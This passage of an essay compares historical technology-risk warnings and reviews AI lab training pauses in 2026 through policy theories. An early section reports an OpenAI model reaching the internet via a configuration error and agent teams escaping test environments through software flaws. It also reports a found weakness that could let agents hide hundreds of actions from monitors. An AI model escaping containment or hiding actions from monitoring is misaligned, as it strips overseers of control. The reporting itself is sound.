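| OpenAI | About two weeks in August | Some training of its newest models | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Riskier training exercises and outside cyber tests | Apparently its own models' break-ins during tests |
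| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model's unauthorised access to the internet |
| Anthropic | November to January at the earliest | The first stage of training its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's September pause began eight days after Altman endorsed a slower pace, but the endorsement did not cause it. The pause came after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and they succeeded by several routes. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company said it had found no easy route that also hid the agents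 from its monitors.

Outside reviewers had found something similar. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says they had discovered a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

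These pauses ended when the companies thought they had fixed the problem. They were more like an airline grounding its aircraft after a fault than the pause the 2023 signatories had asked for, which was meant to come before anything went wrong. Still, OpenAI's staff had to notice the problem and be willing to stop an expensive project, and years of argument about dangerous models may have made that easier.

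### Anthropic's six weeks

Only Anthropic's November delay was not prompted by an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before it trained the next generation. He called six weeks a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others would follow. UA.News reports that smaller experiments continued and made up for part of the lost time.

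Outsiders had no way to confirm the delay. Readers of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would have used its computers for something else anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date. It also found the best evidence that the delay was real, a prospectus filed on 26 October in which Anthropic told investors about a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there could have exposed the company to lawsuits.

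The prospectus came before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei published the news. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise cannot be credited to him, but investors clearly did not panic. Because the delay did Anthropic so little harm in the market, it is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears. It may have hurt the company more in the AI race, where a competitor could use the six weeks.

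Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He wanted Congress to make companies assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, with testing by government agencies or licensed experts. Under his proposal, regulators could block models that were too dangerous, which is close to the licensing Altman had proposed in 2023. The federal law would mostly set a minimum, and states could go further.

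One of his proposals would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, except for safety work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In a hypothetical case, a company produces a new leading model every 120 days and can do no work on the next one during the wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 134 days and slow progress by about 10 per cent, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 33 to 43 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could continue with the older model, and Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety.

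Hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and said those limits should change over time. Brockman was now proposing a limit on his own product, about 15 months after financing opponents of strict rules.

Some people who fear extinction thought all this was far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted the United States to pause research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he wanted American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On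 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the proposals on state law and liability but doubted the strategy behind them. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to its rivals. He admits that this works best if Anthropic leads, and that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thought even Anthropic's best practices were badly inadequate, so spreading them did not justify the extra speed.

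Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if its security has not improved enough by January. The evaluators who have begun working inside the company may be able to tell the public whether it applied that standard, if their terms let them publish what they see.

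## Why the later warnings led to institutions and the 2000 warning did not

Joy in 2000 and Hinton in 2023 both said that machines might one day replace humanity. Within seven months of Hinton's warning, two governments had announced institutes to test AI models for danger, but no institution can be clearly traced to Joy's essay. Joy's warning also had less effect than the biologists' appeal of 1974 and the AI warnings of 2014 and 2015. Comparing the four cases shows what Joy's lacked, although it cannot isolate a single cause.

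### Four cases side by side

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Joy, 2000 | AI, 2014–15 | AI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the exact field | High; two signers had developed the technique | Low; a computer designer writing about three other fields | Mixed; Russell was an expert, Musk and Hawking were not | High; inventors of the methods and heads of the companies |
| Number and coordination of speakers | A committee backed by the National Academy of Sciences | One author | Separate famous speakers, then a conference and a joint letter | Hundreds or thousands of signatories, gathered by two non-profits |
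| Product people could use | None | None | Speech and image recognition, far from the machines people feared | ChatGPT |
| Size and precision of the request | Small and precise | Very large and vague | Small and vague | From nothing specific (extinction statement) to a fairly precise pause |
| Money and organisations ready to act | The NIH, which paid for most of the work | None committed to his proposal | A new institute and a donor with $10 million | Several institutes and donors, and a £100 million British taskforce |
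| Developers to regulate | Few | Many, in three fields | Not relevant to a request for research | A handful at the frontier |
| Competing events | Watergate, recession | Stock-market crash, then the attacks of 2001 | Ebola, fighting in Ukraine | Inflation, wars in Ukraine and Gaza |
| Highest level clearly reached | Binding rules | Published replies | Money | Binding rules |

Competing events explain the least, because the warnings that led to institutions also competed with major news. President Nixon resigned a few weeks after Berg's letter appeared, and the war in Gaza began less than four weeks before the Bletchley summit. The crash and the attacks of 2001 hurt Joy's cause mainly by changing what people thought about technology and danger.

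A popular product does not explain the difference either, since the warnings from the biologists and the 2015 signatories led to institutions without one. The biologists did have something close to a product, though. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, points out that their fears were speculative but concerned particular experiments that people could soon do with existing equipment, and that Berg's laboratory had already made one worrying hybrid molecule. Joy, by contrast, warned about machines that did not exist.

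The remaining explanations are expertise, coordination, a small request and ready money. (The number of developers may matter too, but only when somebody has to regulate them.) Joy had none of the four, while the speakers in the other cases had each to some degree. The four also tend to occur together. A group has to agree on its wording, which usually makes the request smaller, and an organisation with money can find experts and bring them together. Grace reports that the biologists kept their list of deferred experiments short partly so that colleagues would accept it.

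The clearest change between 2015 and 2023 was in who led action on AI risk. Grace was writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wanted to know whether its own efforts were hopelessly ambitious. She found that eminent molecular biologists had led the action in their field in 1974, whereas AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk in 2015. By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were leading it, and governments did far more. But ChatGPT had also arrived by then, so the governments' response can't be credited to the two researchers alone.

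### Problem, proposal and politics

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why officials take up some subjects and leave others that seem just as serious. Drawing largely on American health and transport policy, he described three mostly independent streams.

1. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a crisis or an alarming statistic.
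2. Specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone asks for them, and drop the ones that look unworkable.
3. Politics changes through elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

A policy window opens when the three coincide and usually closes soon after. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs put their own time, money or reputation into a proposal and try to have it ready when the window opens.

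Officials could do little with Joy's warning in 2000 because nothing had yet gone wrong with nanotechnology or intelligent robots. In genetics, by contrast, regulators had a death to respond to and a particular kind of trial to watch. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial in September 1999, and American regulators announced closer monitoring of such trials the week before Joy's broadcasts.

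Joy had no proposal that an official could have turned into a rule, and the politics of the time were against him. In January 2000 President Clinton had announced a national nanotechnology programme and asked Congress to give it about $500 million, and neither party wanted to campaign against the computer industry at the height of a boom.

A policy window opened for one of Joy's three fields after the anthrax letters of 2001, and Congress used it to extend the 1996 rules on dangerous microbes. Kingdon would expect this, since the rules already existed and only needed to be made stricter. Joy spent those years on two books about plague and its remedies that he never published, so he had no proposal ready when Congress acted.

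All three streams were stronger in 2023. Officials could try the product themselves, and its inventors were telling them that later versions might be dangerous. No AI disaster had occurred, so the evidence of a problem was still largely demonstrations and the word of eminent people.

Proposals were also already available. In *Looking through a policy window*, a paper that circulated before the pause letter, Schiff wrote that dozens of countries had preliminary AI strategies but relatively few had formal rules. He expected the 2020s to be a busy decade for AI policy and thought people were still competing over which problems and solutions would count. The European Union had a draft law, and the institutes founded since 2014 had staff who could explain to a minister what a model test or an audit might involve.

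The politics varied by country. The European Parliament was amending its bill, and Sunak wanted an international role for Britain. The Institute for Government said he was rushing to hold a summit before Britain had settled its own position on regulation, but it accepted that he cared about the subject, since a summit on AI was unlikely to win votes. Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety, Tegmark at the Future of Life Institute, and Clifford, Sunak's adviser, all fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs.

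Under Kingdon's model, measures that already had a draft or an office should do best, and they mostly did. European legislators added duties for general-purpose models to a bill they were already considering, and the British institute grew out of an already funded taskforce. The licensing agency Altman proposed would have had to start from nothing, and Congress has not created it.

But the model can be made to fit almost anything. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content* (2026) uses it to suggest that a window may be approaching for age ratings on songs, a measure the paper itself proposes. Once a law has passed, an analyst can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and favorable politics. The model is most convincing here for the smaller matter of the microbe rules, where it explains why a warning and a window in the same field did not coincide.

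### How a warning gets louder

Kingdon's account starts roughly at the point where officials have noticed a danger. The social amplification of risk, a theory that *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020) applied to Twitter posts about AI, deals with how the danger comes to their attention. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wanted to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous alarm, while serious ones such as radon gas in houses cause very little. One of their examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The escaped radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter rules and great expense for nuclear companies.

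In one theory of risk, society acts like a stereo receiver that may strengthen or weaken a signal about a danger, first as information travels and again as institutions respond. A warning from a group of Nobel laureates may get through where a press release from the nuclear industry would not. People also tend to believe a claim more when several sources repeat it.

In 2000, television and newspapers carried Joy's warning to millions of people within days, but few of them had any reason to pass it on. No campaign group or agency took up relinquishment as its cause, and technology companies weakened the warning's effect by carrying on as usual. For several years Joy himself was the main person spreading the warning, through talks and interviews, and attention faded when he tired of it.

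In 2023 the people who heard the warning repeated it. The Center for AI Safety gathered signatures for its one-sentence warning, and newspapers reported them. Sunak and von der Leyen then repeated the sentence in speeches, which gave the newspapers something new to report. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* observed that the Bletchley summit, and Sunak's public conversation with Musk as it ended, brought long-term risks to the forefront of the discussion about AI safety.

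Two warnings that get equal attention at first can still have different results, depending on how many of the people who hear them have jobs that involve repeating them. The attention a warning gets may also be weak evidence that it is right. When a prime minister reads out a statement by AI researchers, more people hear it and take it seriously, but he has not checked whether the machines are dangerous.

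Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, call social amplification a framework, not a theory, and report some critics' complaint that nobody can test it. They also describe a study of the American opioid crisis in which the framework helped to organise the history but not to predict where society would respond badly. The same study found that the framework gave too little emphasis to economic incentives, which is a serious gap for AI because the companies that received the warnings stood to make a great deal of money by continuing. Saying that society amplified the 2023 warnings and let Joy's fade partly restates the difference it is meant to explain.

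### ChatGPT without the warnings

The strongest rival explanation is that governments would have had to respond to ChatGPT even without the warnings. It had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release in November 2022. Schoolchildren were handing in essays it had written, and companies were investing heavily in competitors. On this view, Hinton and Bengio were eminent commentators on a subject that politicians could not have avoided, and Joy failed because the public had no comparable product to use in 2000.

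There is good evidence for part of this. British ministers planned their taskforce before the pause letter became public, and Italy blocked ChatGPT over personal data. China's rules for generative AI, published in draft in April 2023 and in force from August, dealt mainly with what the systems could say, the data companies trained them on, and the labelling of their output. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the European Parliament added general-purpose systems to its version of the AI Act in June 2023 and required providers to be open with the businesses that build on their models. All these measures make sense as responses to a popular product, even without any concern about human extinction.

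Popularity alone does not usually make governments hurry, though. Facebook passed a billion users in October 2012, but Britain's main law on social media, the Online Safety Act, became law only in October 2023. Setting up an institute is much easier than passing a law, so this comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the AI warnings. A third possible cause is politicians' embarrassment about social media. Senator Blumenthal opened Altman's hearing by saying that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not make the same mistake with AI. That embarrassment could have sped up the response to AI even if Hinton had kept quiet.

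The order of events is better evidence that the warnings shaped the measures than that they caused them. In Britain, the warnings came after the taskforce was funded but before the decision to spend the money on testing for extreme dangers. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and a framing of AI as a threat to humanity. ChatGPT by itself raised concerns about cheating, fraud and lost jobs, but the idea that a later model might escape control had to come from elsewhere. That spring it came largely from the people who had built the technology.

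The dates cannot show whether officials would have reached that idea without the warnings, and some already employed advisers who held it. They also cannot fully separate the two causes, because ChatGPT and its successors helped to produce the warnings. Hinton and Bengio both said that the new models had changed their minds. It is hard to imagine hundreds of researchers seeing the same progress and none of them saying anything in public.

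The earlier AI warnings are a partial test of how much ChatGPT mattered. They came in 2014 and 2015, before it existed, and still led to grants and new organisations, though to hardly any government action. Even without any warnings, governments would probably have regulated chatbots after 2022, and the EU might well have covered general-purpose models. But it is much less likely that Britain would have had an institute looking for signs that a model could evade human control, or that thirty countries would have nominated advisers for a report chaired by Bengio.

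### What Joy could have done differently

Some of Joy's disadvantages were his own doing. He wrote alone, although he knew many eminent people and had recently co-chaired a presidential committee. He did not found an institute, as Tegmark and four others did in 2014, though he had the money and connections to do so. He chose relinquishment as the remedy even though Kurzweil was offering him a narrower version of it, and he deliberately left detailed proposals out of the essay to make it more striking.

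Joy also seems to have missed an opportunity. The federal government was about to fund a good deal of nanotechnology research and could have attached conditions to the grants, as the NIH did for recombinant DNA. Joy could have asked it not to fund any device designed to copy itself outside a laboratory. Hardly anyone was trying to build one, so the condition would have restricted very little research, and officials could easily have agreed to it.

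It might also have achieved almost nothing, and another group's experience suggests that circumstances mattered a great deal. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, Drexler's organisation, published guidelines for nanotechnology developers, including a rule that artificial replicators must not be able to reproduce in a natural environment. The institute was established and knew the subject, and its rules were far more precise than Joy's. No government made them binding, because there were no replicators yet and so no urgent need to regulate them.

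Joy could not have changed that, become a geneticist, or turned three large fields with many private investors into one small field with a single main funder. Grace lists other unplanned advantages that the biologists had. Some were already uneasy about tumour viruses, and they had met at Asilomar in 1973 to discuss the dangers. Protests over the Vietnam War had accustomed scientists to arguing about their responsibilities, and a 1971 film, *The Andromeda Strain*, had shown the public a deadly microbe from space.

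Joy's 2005 article with Kurzweil gives a little evidence about his choices. If the article did help to start the pandemic fund, Joy achieved more by asking for less, even though he still had no training in biology. But he had also gained a co-author and become a partner in a firm with money to invest, so the smaller request was not the only change.

Joy's choices probably explain why he left no organisation, since people with fewer advantages have founded them. His choices explain the lack of binding rules less well, because even if he had been well organised and had proposed a short list of experiments to forbid, he would have been asking governments to restrain something they could not yet see and had just decided to fund.

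### Asking for less

A less flattering explanation is that the later warnings succeeded because they asked for things that did not obstruct anyone. Companies can keep building models while governments fund research, test the models and hold summits, whereas the relinquishment Joy proposed would have required them to stop.

*On the UK Summit* lists the aims that Clifford announced for the Bletchley summit in September 2023, including a shared understanding of the risks, a process for working together, and a chance to show how safe AI could do good around the world. The British side wrote on PoliticsHome that it "can't hope to resolve all the questions" at one meeting. The companies were comfortable enough with AI safety to organise around it themselves. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum, whose stated purpose was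 to advance safety research.

The pause letter is the best available test because it shared so much with the extinction statement. Both appeared in the same spring, when the same product was in the news, and some people, including Bengio and Russell, signed both. The letter had far more names and was written by an organisation with nine years' experience. But its central request was large, and it was not met. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that "there was no pause".

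Most of the letter's smaller requests fared better than the pause. The EU has since written rules for marking AI-generated material and created an office to supervise general-purpose models, Britain funds safety research, and Biden's order briefly made companies report very large training runs. The request for liability was an exception, as the European Commission dropped its draft law on the subject in 2025. Nobody can show that the letter caused any of this. But the same people signed every request, so their prominence cannot explain why governments took up some and not the pause.

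More ambitious requests to the Bletchley summit also failed. *Taking control* (2023) recommended that Britain announce a second summit within three months to create a multinational organisation for advanced AI by treaty. It also recommended that governments agree on a global cap on the computing power developers could use for dangerous systems, and require companies to show that a system was safe before developing it. The governments at Bletchley adopted neither the treaty body nor the cap. Similarly, California's governor vetoed one bill and signed a milder one by the same senator a year later.

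The explanation that modest requests are more likely to succeed therefore has stronger evidence than most of the others, but the size of a request also affects who will sign it. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, so the letter lacked the signatures of the people who could have carried out the pause. A smaller request might succeed because powerful people sign it, and not only because it is easier to grant.

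Some requests to stop do succeed. The biologists' moratorium lasted about seven months, longer than the pause the 2023 signatories wanted, and Grace stresses that everyone observed it although nobody enforced it. Biologists who put off two kinds of experiment could still do others, whereas an AI company that stopped training its best model would have risked losing customers and staff to any rival that did not stop. According to Grace, Berg thought people later lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research because of the prospect of commercial products. Whether people accept a halt seems to depend on how much they expect to lose to competitors during it, and the biologists of 1974 had less to lose than the AI companies of 2023.

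The comparison is also partly unfair, because it judges each warning by what the speaker asked for. The same summit looks like a success if he asked for a summit and a failure if he asked for a ban. Judged against the danger they described, the signatories of 2023 got very little, and so did Joy. In 2003 Congress funded research on the ethics of nanotechnology, which the 2015 signatories would have counted as a success, but it was nothing like what Joy had wanted.

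### Four cases and one failure

Four cases are too few to test seven factors. If every factor were irrelevant and a coin toss decided whether each case had it, a given factor would be absent in Joy's case and present in the other three one time in 16. With seven independent factors, the chance that at least one would fit this pattern is 1 − (15/16)⁷, or about 36 per cent. Four factors in the table fit it. That would be very unlikely by luck if the factors were independent and someone had chosen and scored them before knowing how the cases ended. But the four tend to occur together, and anyone who scores Joy's request as "very large and vague" already knows that it came to nothing.

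The cases are not independent either. The Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations ready to act in 2023, grew out of the worries of 2014, and its 2017 conference at Asilomar deliberately recalled the biologists' earlier meeting there. The last two columns of the table describe something closer to one long campaign than to two separate tests. Without Musk's money for AI safety in 2015, the 2023 column might look different too.

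Two older warnings show how well the factors apply to cases outside the table. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret from Germany. A group in Paris refused and published, but by 1940 American physicists and journals were withholding such papers. Szilard was an expert making a narrow request in a small field, so his eventual success fits the pattern.

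Franck's committee does not fit this explanation. It had expertise, an agreed text, at least one small and precise request (a demonstration of the bomb) and only one government to persuade. It did not even get a public hearing, because the country was at war and the report was secret. Expertise, coordination and a modest request are therefore not enough when the people in power have already made up their minds.

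The hardest problem to correct is that this comparison includes only famous warnings. Joy's essay is the only failure in the table, and it is unusual because far more people read it than read most successful warnings. Nobody keeps a list of the engineers and scientists whose warnings about their own work got no attention. If many of them were experts who had organised themselves and asked for something small, the factors that seem to explain Joy's failure would look much less important.
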